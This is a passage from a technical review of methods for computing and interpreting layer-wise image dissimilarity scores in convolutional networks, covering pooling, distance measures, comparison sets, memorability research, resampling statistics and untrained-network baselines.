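A feature map records whether a feature appears and where. Flattening keeps that information, while spatial pooling reduces each map to a single number, usually its average or maximum.

If a feature moves within the image, its activation moves within the feature map. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) calls this property shift-equivariance, unlike shift-invariance, where the output stays identical. Correlation compares patterns unit by unit, so a feature that has moved counts as a different feature.

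Take a feature map with six positions in a row. An edge in the first position gives the pattern (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the same edge one place to the right gives (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Both patterns have an average of 1/6, so the active unit deviates from it by 5/6 and each of the others by −1/6. The correlation is

$$r=\frac{2\cdot\frac{5}{6}\cdot\left(-\frac{1}{6}\right)+4\cdot\left(-\frac{1}{6}\right)^2}{\left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^2+5\cdot\left(-\frac{1}{6}\right)^2}=\frac{-\frac{6}{36}}{\frac{30}{36}}=-0.2$$

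The shifted edge therefore has a dissimilarity of 1.2 from the original, more than two unrelated patterns would have. Pooling makes the two images identical, because both have an average of 1/6 and a maximum of 1.

Flattening can make an image count as distinct because of its layout alone. Suppose six images contain the same edge, five of them in the first position and one in the second. With flattening and a plain average, the odd one out scores 1.2 and the others score 0.24 each. With pooling, all six score the same. An ordinary photograph of a dog might score high at layer 1 because the dog stands at the left edge of the frame, while most of the comparison photographs have their subject in the centre. Activations in real photographs vary more smoothly than in the edge example, so the correlation usually falls gradually as the subject shifts.

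Hovhannisyan and colleagues found a related pattern in pictures of 995 kinds of object with the backgrounds removed. When they plotted the pictures by similarity at layer 3, objects with similar outlines were grouped together, with thin upright objects in one area and round ones in another.

Most of the recent studies flatten the feature maps, including those of Mehta and Bonner and of Shang and colleagues. *Task-relevant representational spaces* averages over positions instead. Flattening makes sense because layout is a real property of a photograph. A bright sky above a dark field is a different picture from a dark sky above a bright field. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) objects that measures which ignore a layer's spatial structure can treat very different arrangements as identical. As a compromise for comparing layers of different networks, it proposes shifting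 whole sets of feature maps together until they match as well as possible. The best shift was usually close to zero, so the extra computation may not be worthwhile.

Pooling the convolutional layers doesn't remove position information from the fully connected layers, which have no maps to pool. Lee and colleagues moved 200 cut-out objects to every possible position on a white background and compared the activations by cosine similarity. For the larger objects, the average similarity to the same object in the top-left corner was 0.83 at AlexNet's layer 6, 0.95 at layer 7 and 0.92 at layer 8. The white background shared by every image probably raised these values. A linear classifier trained on layer 6 activations identified whether the object was in the left or right half of the image with 99.9% accuracy. A profile with pooled convolutional layers may therefore be fairly insensitive to position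 up to layer 5 and become sensitive to it again at layer 6.

The same classifier was right 99.2% of the time on ResNet-50, even though that network averages each map over positions before its final layer. Image borders and the reduction in map size between layers probably leave some information about position in the averages. Lee and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 is more sensitive to shifts than AlexNet, but this depends on the layer. In the top-left comparison, ResNet-50's final layer averaged 0.945, slightly below AlexNet's layer 7 but above its layer 8.

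Flattening also takes more storage than pooling. AlexNet's first layer produces 290,400 numbers per image, or about 30 gigabytes for the 26,107 photographs in THINGS at four bytes per number. Pooling reduces this to 96 numbers per image, or about 10 megabytes in all. Computing both versions is useful where storage allows. If an image scores high with flattening but not with pooling, the high score is probably due to its layout.

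### What each distance measure ignores

Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance all compare patterns unit by unit, but they differ in which changes affect them. The table compares the pattern (3, 2, 1, 0) with three altered versions of itself. It gives the first three measures as one minus the similarity, so a zero means that the change does not affect the measure.

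| Change | New pattern | Pearson | Spearman | Cosine | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double every activation | (6, 4, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.74 |
| Add 2 to every activation | (5, 4, 3, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 4.00 |
| Triple the largest activation | (9, 2, 1, 0) | 0.11 | 0 | 0.08 | 6.00 |

Pearson correlation and cosine similarity are equal when both patterns have an average of zero, as *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes. Otherwise they can give different answers about which images are most alike. For example, (2, 1, 1, 1) is more similar to (1, 0, 0, 0) than (3, 1, 0, 0) is by correlation (1 versus 0.94), but less similar by cosine similarity (0.76 versus 0.95). *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) uses Pearson and states that the two measures rank similarities in the same order, which may hold for its data but isn't true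 in general.

Spearman correlation uses only the ranks of the activations. Rectified patterns contain many exact zeros, which all share one rank, so the result depends heavily on which units are active at all. *Task-relevant representational spaces* compared layers with human ratings using Spearman correlation, then repeated the comparison with Pearson and obtained similar results.

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two patterns, and Ayzenberg and Lourenco used it at every layer. Expanding its square shows how response magnitude enters. Write |*x*| and |*y*| for the lengths of the two patterns and θ for the angle between them:

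$$|x-y|^2=|x|^2+|y|^2-2\,x\cdot y=(|x|-|y|)^2+2\,|x|\,|y|\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the squared difference in response magnitude. The second depends on the angle and on both magnitudes. Cosine similarity keeps only cos θ. Pearson correlation is also the cosine of an angle, measured after subtracting each pattern's average. If the researcher subtracts these averages and then divides each pattern by its length, the first term vanishes and the squared distance becomes 2(1 − *r*), twice the correlation dissimilarity.

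Suppose 100 images have patterns at right angles to one another, 99 of them with a length of 1 and one with a length of 3. The long pattern is √10 ≈ 3.16 away from each of the others, which are only √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. Euclidean distance therefore makes it the most distinct image, while cosine similarity makes all 100 equally distinct. With real photographs, average Euclidean distance can be almost interchangeable with response magnitude, which is the length of the pattern. Magnitude may be worth studying, but recording it separately is clearer than mixing it into the distance.

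Adding the same pattern to every image's activations can change correlations but not Euclidean distances, because the addition cancels in *x* − *y*. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) describes this as an advantage when the baseline of a brain recording is unreliable. For the same reason, subtracting the mean pattern, which ruins correlation-based scores, leaves Euclidean ones unchanged.

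For dissimilarity scores, Pearson correlation is a reasonable default, with Spearman as a check.

### Units that dominate the comparison

If one unit in a 4,096-unit layer has a standard deviation of 100 across images and the others each have a standard deviation of 1, that unit contributes 10,000 of the total variance of 14,095, and therefore 71% of the average squared Euclidean distance between images. It can also dominate Pearson correlation and cosine similarity.

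Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a single unit can dominate cosine similarity in language models, which represent each word as a pattern of activations. In two layers of one model, XLNet, one of the 768 units accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine similarity between random words. When they removed one unit from the final layer, the similarities computed from the remaining units explained only 3% of the variance in the original ones. Yet the dominant units did not have a correspondingly large influence on the models' predictions.

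A unit with a large, constant activation raises all the similarities but does little to distinguish images, whereas a unit that varies widely can determine which images look alike. Convolutional networks may also have this problem. Mehta and Bonner report occasional very large activations in some feature maps of their ResNet-50s trained on broad groups, though they do not say whether these distorted the distances. A simple check is to remove the five units with the highest variance and see whether the images keep their ranking.

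The usual remedy is to standardise each unit by subtracting its average over all images and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this brought the similarities closer to human judgements about words. But subtracting every unit's average is the same as subtracting the mean pattern, which makes average dissimilarity scores lose most of their meaning. Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the average avoids this problem.

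Scaling amplifies units that rarely respond. If a unit is active for one image in 1,000 and zero for the rest, dividing by its standard deviation turns that one activation into about 31.6, however weak it was originally. The image may count as distinct because of a tiny response in a single unit. *Intraclass clustering* (2021) avoids this problem by standardising units before rectification and then shifting each one so that it is active for 25% of the images. This method suits comparisons between pairs of images better than average scores, because it makes the units' averages more alike and so flattens the mean pattern. Units that are zero for every image have a standard deviation of zero and can't be scaled, so researchers should drop them.

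### What to report

Studies differ in how they prepare images. *Hippocampal transformations occur along dimensions of memory interference* resized each photograph to 224 × 224 pixels, which squashes any picture that isn't square. Mehta and Bonner resized the shorter side to 256 pixels and kept the central 224 × 224. For a photograph with sides in the ratio 4:3, this crop keeps about 57% of the area and may cut off a subject near the edge.

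A researcher could also attach scores to the wrong images if the file order changes. Muttenthaler and Hebart warn that Windows, macOS and Ubuntu sort file names differently, so their software saves the names in the order it processed the images.

| Choice | Effect on the profile | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Network and training | Sets the number of layers and the features they represent | Architecture, training images and task, source of the weights, software version |
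| Copy of the network | Changes the dissimilarities, especially in deeper layers | Random seed or weight file, and results from any second copy |
| Image preparation | Cropping can remove objects, and resizing can distort them | Input size, cropping, colour normalisation, file names in order |
| Layers | A subset can miss abrupt changes, especially after layer 1 | Exact module names and how the researcher chose them |
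| Rectification | Removes differences between negative activations | Before or after rectification, and before or after the network's own pooling |
| Last layer | Makes the score depend on the training classes | Whether it is included, and as class scores or probabilities |
| Flattening or spatial pooling | Flattening makes early layers sensitive to layout | Which one, and whether pooling takes the average or the maximum |
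| Scaling of units | Limits high-variance units but amplifies rarely active ones | Formula, images used to compute the standard deviations, units dropped |
| Distance measure | Determines whether response magnitude and extreme activations count | Exact formula, including any centring |
| Averaging | The Fisher transform gives close matches more weight | Comparison set, Fisher or plain average, treatment of duplicates |

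## Choosing the comparison images and estimating uncertainty

An image's dissimilarity score depends on the other images in the set, so changing them changes the score even when the image, the network and the layer stay the same.

The four-image example shows how much a score can change with the comparison images. Image D, with the pattern (0, 3, 1, 2), was the most distinct of the four. Suppose a researcher adds three images with similar patterns: E = (1, 3, 0, 2), F = (0, 3, 2, 1) and G = (0, 2, 1, 3). Each correlates with D at 0.8.

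| Image | Score among the first four | Score among all seven |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| B | 1.000 | 1.333 |
| C | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| D | 1.267 | 0.733 |
| E | – | 0.667 |
| F | – | 0.800 |
| G | – | 1.000 |

D drops from the highest score to below the new average of 0.886, and B becomes the most distinct image. D drops only because the new images moved the mean pattern towards it; its correlations with A, B and C haven't changed.

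Images that are similar at one layer may differ at another, so the comparison set also affects the shape of a profile. Adding fifty photographs of kitchens under red light would probably lower the red-lit dog's score in the first layer, but might have little effect in the late layers, where a kitchen has less in common with a dog. A researcher could unintentionally flatten an early peak this way.

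### Changing what people remember by changing the set

People reliably recognise some photographs better than others. Psychologists call this memorability, and many treat it as intrinsic to the photograph, like brightness. Simpson, Wixted and Brady (2026), in *Memorability as An Emergent Property*, argue that memorability comes from how distinct an image is among the images people study with it.

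Simpson and colleagues started with a simulation in REM (Retrieving Effectively from Memory), a standard model of recognition. REM compares a test item with every stored memory and calculates how much more likely the match would be for a studied item than for a new one. Matches on rare features count more, because new items seldom produce them. The researchers generated 26,107 items, the number of images in THINGS, and picked 1,600 at random. Each item was a list of 49 random numbers with no meaning. In each of 10,000 simulated experiments, the model stored 40 items and then classified 20 of those and 20 new ones as studied or new.

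Some items were consistently more memorable than others, as measured by hits minus false alarms. Memorability fell as an item's summed similarity to the rest of the set rose (r = −0.56). Summed similarity was calculated from the average Euclidean distance to the other items, so it is close to a reversed dissimilarity score that uses random features instead of a layer's activations.

Consistent differences between items can therefore arise even when the features have no meaning. But memory in the simulation depends on more than the study list. REM calculates rarity from the distribution that generated the items, so an item with rare values keeps some of its advantage whatever else is on the list.

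Simpson and colleagues then tested 50 students on eight lists of 40 THINGS photographs. They built each list around five critical images, one from each fifth of an earlier memorability ranking. From most to least memorable, the critical images came with eight, six, two, one and zero similar images. To find similar images, they averaged dissimilarity matrices from AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet18 and CLIP, using the last layer before each network's output. Images that were originally more memorable tended to be less memorable in the new lists (correlation of −0.50).

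With 40 critical images, a correlation of −0.50 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.70 to −0.22, so the correlation is fairly certain to be negative, but its size is uncertain. The design also ties the number of look-alikes to original memorability, so memorable images could still have an intrinsic advantage that eight look-alikes outweigh. Lists that gave every critical image the same number of look-alikes would help to separate the effect of memorability from that of look-alikes.

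In further experiments, Simpson and colleagues varied the database instead of the lists. They built three sets of 1,600 THINGS images and tested 150 people on random lists from each. They described the images by 49 features that earlier work had derived from human similarity judgements, such as how strongly an object relates to body parts or electronics. In the full database, features that go with good memory also tend to go with low summed similarity (r = −0.61 across the features). THINGS has relatively few animate objects and many tools and electronic devices, so a face resembles fewer of the other images than a chainsaw does.

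One set kept this structure, and its features predicted memory much as in the full database (r = 0.84). In another set, which had many images with the originally memorable features and few with the others, the relationship partly reversed (r = −0.33). In both sets, features associated with better memory were again associated with lower summed similarity, with correlations of −0.89 and −0.75. Simpson and colleagues attribute the modest size of the reversal to THINGS having too few animate images to invert its structure fully.

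Distinctness varied less in the remaining set. The standard deviation of summed similarity fell from 0.00322 to 0.00156, reducing the variance by about 77%, but the features' average squared correlation with memory fell by only 27% (p = 0.036). Simpson and colleagues expected the correlation to fall less than the variance because they had equalised kinds of object rather than individual photographs, and because 49 features miss some of what makes people confuse two images. A remaining intrinsic component would have the same effect. This experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

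### The case for intrinsic memorability

The main evidence on the other side is that memorability persists across large changes of context. Bylinskii, Isola and colleagues (2015), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic effects on image memorability*, tested the same photographs in two settings. According to their companion paper, *Modeling Context Effects on Image Memorability*, they used 1,754 target scenes from 21 categories. Some participants saw only one category, such as bridges, while others saw all 21 mixed. Hit rates in the two settings had a rank correlation of 0.60. People also agreed within categories, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.86 between the rankings from two halves of the participants (Bylinskii, 2015, *Computational Understanding of Image Memorability*). *The effect of intrinsic image memorability on recollection and familiarity* cites this research for the view that distinctiveness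 only moderately determines memorability.

The same data contain clear context effects, though. Bylinskii and colleagues measured an image's distinctiveness by how few other images lay near it in a late layer of a network trained to recognise places. Distinctiveness correlated with hit rates at only 0.26 within categories and 0.24 across them, but the change in an image's distinctiveness between the two settings correlated at 0.35 with the change in its hit rate. For example, one bridge that looked like a pasture was memorable among bridges but less so once the set included pastures.

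In *Memorability*, Bylinskii, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2021) describe a strong intrinsic component of memorability, but note that features extracted from the pixels account for only about half the variance in scores. They suggest that differences between people and contexts may explain the rest.

Simpson and colleagues reply that mixing the categories changes how distinct the images are but doesn't change their order much. They simulated both settings with 21 categories of 300 items, where members of the same category shared 10 of their 49 features. Memorability in the two settings had a rank correlation of 0.60, the same as for people, and summed similarity correlated at 0.93. They give the real example of a picture of Thomas the Tank Engine in the amusement park category, which is as unusual among roller coasters as among mountains. Random lists from one database preserve this ordering,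 so averaging over many lists doesn't remove the effect of distinctness.

The reply persuasively shows that stability doesn't prove intrinsic memorability, but the 0.93 depends heavily on the simulation's design. The other 39 features vary independently of category, so no simulated bridge can look like a pasture. Real photographs would probably change rank more often.

There is a similar dispute about models that predict memorability from a single image, without any information about the study list. Their success could be taken as evidence that memorability is a property of the image, but Simpson and colleagues argue that the scores used in training already reflect the database they came from. They cite tests by Hagen and Espeseth in which one such model, ResMem, explained about 45% of the variance on images like those in its training set but only 5% on THINGS.

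The comparison set has a large effect on memory, but the evidence does not show that images have no intrinsic memorability. Simpson and colleagues propose a fair test, which is to check whether memorable images keep their advantage in a context that neutralises their distinctness. Whatever the result, dissimilarity scores are by definition relative to the comparison set.

### Choosing a comparison set

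Simpson and colleagues point out that no set of images is neutral. A set evenly spaced in people's mental representation would leave no differences in distinctness to study. A set that matched how often things occur in the world would be full of ants and leaves, and one that matched human experience would have far more blades of grass than elephants.

The choice of comparison images should therefore depend on the question. If researchers want to explain what people remembered, the natural comparison set is the images those people studied, or the pool their study lists came from. To make a general claim about how unusual a photograph is, researchers need a sample from a wider population, and they should name that population.

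**Category balance.** Suppose a set has 90 images of dogs and 10 of motorcycles, and that images correlate at 0.5 within a category and 0.1 between categories. Each dog image then scores 0.540 and each motorcycle image 0.864. With 50 of each, every image would score 0.702, so the motorcycle images score higher in the first set only because there are fewer of them.

Weighting can correct that imbalance if it is an accident of collection. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) proposes importance weights for a related problem. Each item's weight is its intended frequency divided by its actual frequency. With an intended frequency of 0.5 for each category, each dog gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each motorcycle gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. Ten motorcycles then carry half the total weight, so one odd motorcycle can distort the scores.

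If participants saw nine dogs for every motorcycle, the score should reflect that imbalance. Simpson and colleagues therefore gave more weight to object categories with more photographs. Even with equal numbers of images per category, some images can have more close matches than others, because cockpits, for example, look much more alike than amusement parks do.

**Set size.** If an image's correlations with the others have a standard deviation of 0.15, their average has a standard error of about 0.021 with 50 comparison images and 0.005 with 1,000. Whether 50 is enough depends on how much the scores vary between images. If their standard deviation is 0.05, an error of 0.021 will reorder many images, although some of the error shifts all scores together and doesn't affect their order. Larger random sets make average scores more precise without systematically raising or lowering them. However,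 they lower nearest-neighbour scores, because extra images can only bring the nearest neighbour closer, so those scores are comparable only between sets of equal size.

**Near-duplicates** distort scores most in small sets. If ten images correlate with a photograph at 0.2, replacing them with near-copies that correlate at 0.9 lowers the photograph's plain-average score by 0.143 in a set of 50, but by only 0.007 in a set of 1,000. It is usually best to keep one image from each cluster of near-duplicates, unless the participants saw them all.

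**Comparing groups.** Suppose a researcher compares 50 photographs of dogs with 50 of assorted objects and scores each group only against itself. The dogs will get low scores because they resemble one another, which reveals little about how unusual any of them is. Scoring both groups against one fixed reference set avoids this. The reference set should contain neither group. With plain averages, the score of an outside image is then

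$$d = 1-u\cdot m_{\text{ref}}$$

where *u* is the image's standardised pattern and *m*<sub>ref</sub> is the mean of the standardised patterns in the reference set. Existing scores stay the same when the study adds new images.

### Resampling the images

The 499,500 pairwise correlations among 1,000 images are far from independent. Each image appears in 999 of them, so replacing one image changes all of those correlations and every other image's score.

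Treating pairs that share an image as independent can make results look much more certain than they are. Suppose 1,000 images form 499,500 pairs, individual correlations have a standard deviation of 0.15, and the images' underlying average correlations have a standard deviation of 0.05. Treating the pairs as independent gives the overall mean a standard error of 0.15/√499,500 ≈ 0.0002. Accounting for shared images gives a standard error of about 2 × 0.05/√1,000 ≈ 0.003, which is about 15 times as large.

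The bootstrap deals with the problem by resampling images instead of pairs:

1. Draw *n* images at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Assemble their dissimilarity matrix from the existing correlations, leaving out any pair that consists of an image and its own copy.
3. Recompute the scores and the result of interest, such as a difference between two groups.
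4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) also leave out the self-pairs in step 2. In their simulations of whole-matrix comparisons, the method gave a good estimate of how much results would vary with new images. To get an interval for one photograph's score, a researcher can keep that photograph fixed and resample only the others.

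The bootstrap treats the images as a random sample from a wider population. It can't reveal a bias in the database, because every resample of THINGS has roughly the same shortage of animals. If a set contains clusters of related images, resampling whole clusters gives an interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

Studies of memory also have to allow for variation between participants. Schütt and colleagues show that resampling participants and images together captures both sources of variation but counts measurement noise three times. Suppose the true variance is 9, with 4 from participants, 3 from images and 2 from noise. Resampling participants alone gives 4 + 2 = 6, and resampling images alone gives 3 + 2 = 5. Resampling both gives 4 + 3 + 3 × 2 = 13. Their correction doubles the sum of the two single estimates and subtracts the joint one, which gives 2 × (6 + 5) − 13 = 9.

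With very few participants, a researcher may be able to draw conclusions only about those people. Nili and colleagues had brain scans from four people, so they tested whether matrices were related by shuffling the image labels. To apply the same test to dissimilarity scores, a researcher would shuffle the memorability values among the images many times and count how often the shuffled correlation is at least as strong as the real one.

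### Split-half reliability

To measure how consistent memorability is, Bylinskii splits the participants in half at random, ranks the images by each half's hit rates, correlates the rankings, and averages the result over many splits. We can measure the consistency of a layer's scores in a similar way, by splitting the comparison images in half, scoring every image against each half, and correlating the two lists of scores.

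Each list uses only half the comparison images, so the correlation *r* understates the reliability of the full scores. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates that reliability as 2*r*/(1 + *r*), so a correlation of 0.75 gives an estimate of 0.86. Bylinskii and colleagues also recommend the formula for deciding how many responses to collect per image, because too few participants make memorability look less consistent than it is.

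A high value means that the scores would change little with another sample from the same source. It is weaker evidence that they would hold in a different database, since both halves share the source's biases. Simpson and colleagues raise this objection to using agreement between participants as evidence for intrinsic memorability.

### Testing many layers and estimating depth

Testing eight independent layers at the 5% level gives a 34% chance of at least one false positive. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* similarly warns about testing many brain regions or models. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each layer's p-value must be at most 0.05/8 = 0.00625.

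This is stricter than necessary when neighbouring layers give similar scores. An alternative is to shuffle the memorability values, correlate them with the scores at all eight layers, and record the largest absolute correlation. After several thousand shuffles, the threshold for every layer is the value that 5% of these maxima exceed. Each shuffle has to be the same at all eight layers to preserve the relationships between their scores.

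A result that passes the significance threshold at layer 5 and just misses it at layer 3 doesn't show that the layers differ. To show that, the researcher needs a bootstrap interval for the difference between them. A researcher who estimates depth by reporting the layer that best matches people's memory or the activity of a brain region also needs to check how often resampling picks the same layer. If layer 5 is the best match in 55% of the resamples and layer 3 in 40%, the data don't clearly identify either as the best match.

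Recording only some of a layer's units adds another source of error. With 1,000 random units, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.03, or more if a few activations are extreme. Averaging over 999 other images doesn't remove this error, because every correlation uses the same units. Repeating the analysis with a second random selection of units shows whether the ranking holds.

When researchers compare whole representations, limited sampling also causes bias. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, studied centred kernel alignment, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how far two systems agree about which images are alike. The simplest version counts each image's similarity to itself, which adds an error that shrinks as the number of images grows. A common correction removes that error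 but still underestimates agreement when there are few units. For representations *a* and *b*, the expected result is approximately the true value multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a+\gamma_a-1}}\;\sqrt{\frac{Q_b}{Q_b+\gamma_b-1}}$$

where *Q* is the number of sampled units and γ is the dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which the patterns vary. For two perfectly aligned representations with 300 dimensions and 200 sampled units each, the expected result is about 0.40 instead of 1.

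This bias can change an estimate of depth. Suppose a researcher samples 200 units from each layer and compares them with one brain region. Layer 3 has a true alignment of 0.50 and 300 dimensions, while layer 5 has a true alignment of 0.40 and 50 dimensions. Sampling the units reduces these alignments to about 0.32 and 0.36, so layer 5 wrongly appears to be better aligned. The limited number of recorded neurons lowers both values by the same factor and doesn't affect their order.

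Using all of a layer's units avoids the problem for the network. For the brain, Chun and colleagues offer an estimator that corrects for both limited images and limited neurons. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) instead infers the similarity that a full recording would show. With 20 of 103 neurons from the visual area V2, the inferred similarity to several network models was consistently higher than the uncorrected similarity.

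## Comparing trained with untrained networks

To find out what training contributes to a layer profile, researchers compare the trained network with an untrained one, which has the same architecture but random weights. The profile of an untrained network can fall steadily from the first layer to the last. The architecture and random weights produce this slope, so the same slope in a trained network is not evidence of learned features.

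### Why random layers make images more alike

Take a network of fully connected, rectified layers with no added constants (biases), and draw its weights at random from a bell curve centred on zero. Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, derived how such a layer changes the angle θ between two inputs. With a very large number of units, the dot product of the two rectified patterns is proportional to sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ. This expression equals π when the inputs point in the same direction, so dividing it by π gives the cosine of the new angle. If *c* is the cosine between the inputs, the cosine between the layer's outputs is

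$$c'=\frac{\sqrt{1-c^2}+(\pi-\arccos c)\,c}{\pi}$$

Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so applying the formula repeatedly gives the cosine at every depth. Two images that start with a cosine of 0 reach 0.318 after the first layer, then 0.494, 0.605 and 0.681 after the next three.

Dissimilarity scores use Pearson correlation, which first subtracts each pattern's average. Before rectification, a wide layer's values for one image follow a bell curve centred on zero. If its standard deviation is σ, the rectified values have an average of σ/√(2π) and an average square of σ²/2. The squared average is therefore 1/π of the average square, and removing it gives

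$$r=\frac{c-1/\pi}{1-1/\pi}$$

The table follows the two unrelated images through four layers, alongside a pair that starts with a cosine of 0.5.

| Layer | Cosine, unrelated pair | Correlation, unrelated pair | Dissimilarity, unrelated pair | Dissimilarity, similar pair | Gap between the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.574 | 0.426 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.257 | 0.743 | 0.464 | 0.279 |
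| 3 | 0.605 | 0.420 | 0.580 | 0.384 | 0.196 |
| 4 | 0.681 | 0.532 | 0.468 | 0.324 | 0.144 |

The dissimilarity of the unrelated pair falls by more than half in four layers because rectification gives every pattern a positive average. Correlation subtracts that average within a layer, so the correlation is still 0 after layer 1. But the next layer's random weights turn the average into a pattern that varies from unit to unit and is the same for all images, which correlation can't remove. For example, if every unit has an activation of about 1 for every image, a unit in the next layer whose weights sum to 3 receives an extra 3, and one whose weights sum to −2 receives an extra −2. This shared pattern makes the images correlate more strongly, so their dissimilarity scores fall.

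The shrinking gap can be mistaken for an effect of training. Suppose ordinary photographs have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, and a photograph of a dog under red light has a cosine of 0 with all of them. In an untrained network, the dog's score is 0.426 above the others at layer 1 but only 0.144 above them at layer 4. A network that had learned to represent colour early and discard it later could produce the same profile. But the dog still ranks first at every layer of the untrained network, because the formula preserves the order of similarity between pairs. Comparing ranks instead of raw scores avoids the mistake.

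The slope also depends on whether the researcher records activations before or after rectification. Before rectification, the values average zero, so their correlation equals the cosine similarity of the previous layer's outputs. The unrelated pair then has dissimilarities of 1, 0.682, 0.506 and 0.395 in successive layers.

### How far the derivation applies to real networks

The assumption that the weights follow a bell curve matters least. *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (2021) proves that wide, fully connected networks behave the same way under much weaker conditions on the weight distribution. *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights* (Bassetti, 2026) does the same for convolutional networks. Real layers have a limited number of units, so their correlations scatter around the predicted values.

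Biases and the choice of nonlinearity matter more. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) studies random networks that use the hyperbolic tangent instead of rectification. Biases make images more alike, because a unit adds the same bias for every image. Large weights make them less alike in these networks. If the biases dominate, any two images converge with depth. With larger weights, the correlation between them settles at an intermediate value, and with still larger weights, at zero. Simulations with 1,000 units per layer matched the theory well. Correlations typically took about 20 layers to approach their final value, so they would still be changing at the end of an eight-layer network.

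In a convolutional layer, the formula applies separately at each position to the two images' patches under the filter. Two beach photographs might have almost identical patches of sky and unrelated patches of sand, and filters in the next layer would blend the similarities of neighbouring positions. Response magnitude also varies between positions, so the conversion to Pearson correlation is no longer exact for flattened patterns.

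Novak, Xiao and colleagues found in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (2018) that, without pooling, very wide random networks behave identically whether or not they use the same filter weights at every position. Pooling makes the similarity between different positions matter too, and the derivation in *Tensor Programs I* (2019) includes this similarity for pairs of pixel positions.

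Max pooling also raises the average that all patterns share. If the nine values in a 3 × 3 window were independent and followed a bell curve, their maximum would average 1.49 standard deviations above zero. Two unrelated images would then have a cosine of about 0.86 after pooling, compared with 0.318 after rectification alone. The effect is smaller in a real feature map because neighbouring values are similar, but pooling could still make an untrained AlexNet lose dissimilarity faster than the table suggests.

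For many architectures, an exact calculation has too many terms, so Novak and colleagues estimate the result by sampling random networks. Similarly, one can estimate a layer profile for untrained networks by running several and averaging their scores.

### Batch normalisation can remove the slope

Many networks newer than AlexNet use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit according to its values over a batch of images. Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach (2021), in *Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks*, showed that it can push the patterns of different images apart. They define an orthogonality gap, which is 0 when all patterns have equal length and lie at right angles, and close to 1 when they all point the same way. For *n* images, layers of *d* units and a positive constant α, the expected gap after ℓ further layers is at most

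$$2\left(1-\tfrac{2}{3}\alpha\right)^{\ell}+\frac{3n}{\alpha\sqrt{d}}$$

The first term shrinks quickly with depth, and the second is smaller in wider layers. The constant α reflects how far the patterns are from being combinations of one another, and it can't exceed 1/√*n*. With eight images, the bound therefore drops below 1 only if the layers have more than about 4,600 units.

The proof also assumes no rectification, so the evidence for ordinary networks comes from experiments. Daneshmand and colleagues passed batches of eight images through two random rectified networks of 30 layers, one fully connected with 100 units per layer and one convolutional with 100 feature maps per layer. The gap grew with depth when the networks had no batch normalisation, but fell and then levelled off when they did.

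Standard batch normalisation subtracts each unit's average over the batch. Their theory omits this step, which strongly affects dissimilarity scores. In a fully connected layer, the subtraction removes the batch's mean pattern, so the scores cluster around 1 if the batch is the comparison set. Rectification usually leaves the average correlation close to zero, so the untrained profile should stay roughly flat near 1. In convolutional layers, batch normalisation subtracts only one number per feature map, so any layout the images share still raises their correlations.

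Batch normalisation can make an untrained network a flawed control. Outside training, it uses stored averages and variances, which start at 0 and 1 in PyTorch, so an untrained network run with these values effectively has no batch normalisation. Mehta and Bonner avoided this problem by re-estimating the stored values for both trained and untrained networks, using images that were not part of their reported results.

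### What training adds at each layer

In *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kalfas, Vinken and Vogels (2018) passed 64 abstract shapes through trained and untrained copies of AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. They compared each layer's dissimilarity matrix with one computed from the responses of 119 neurons in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a region that processes objects at a late stage of vision.

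In the shallow layers, trained and untrained networks matched the neurons about equally well. Training improved the match in the deep convolutional layers, where the correlation with the neural matrix peaked at about 0.6 with training but reached only about 0.4 in the untrained AlexNet. Receptive fields can't explain this difference, since they grow in the same way in both versions.

The untrained matrices changed little from layer to layer, except near the end of the network, and resembled the differences between the images' raw pixels. The cosine formula predicts this, because under it all images become more similar but the most similar pairs stay the same.

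A second analysis used the average distances within six sets of shape pairs. The designers of the sets had made some differences small in pixels but important to the neurons, such as whether an outline was curved or straight. In shallow layers, the correlation between the network's six averages and the neurons' was negative, with or without training. In the trained VGG networks, the correlation rose sharply at the first layer of the fifth convolutional block, which is the 11th of 16 layers in VGG-16 and the 13th of 19 in VGG-19. It rose more gradually in trained AlexNet. A correlation based on only six averages can jump easily, and the rise was less abrupt when Kalfas and colleagues used all 2,016 pairs of shapes.

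Training also gave a significantly better match in the last two layers, but Kalfas and colleagues note that this may be because the untrained networks' match dropped sharply there. Since a drop in the untrained networks can widen the gap, it helps to report both profiles as well as the difference.

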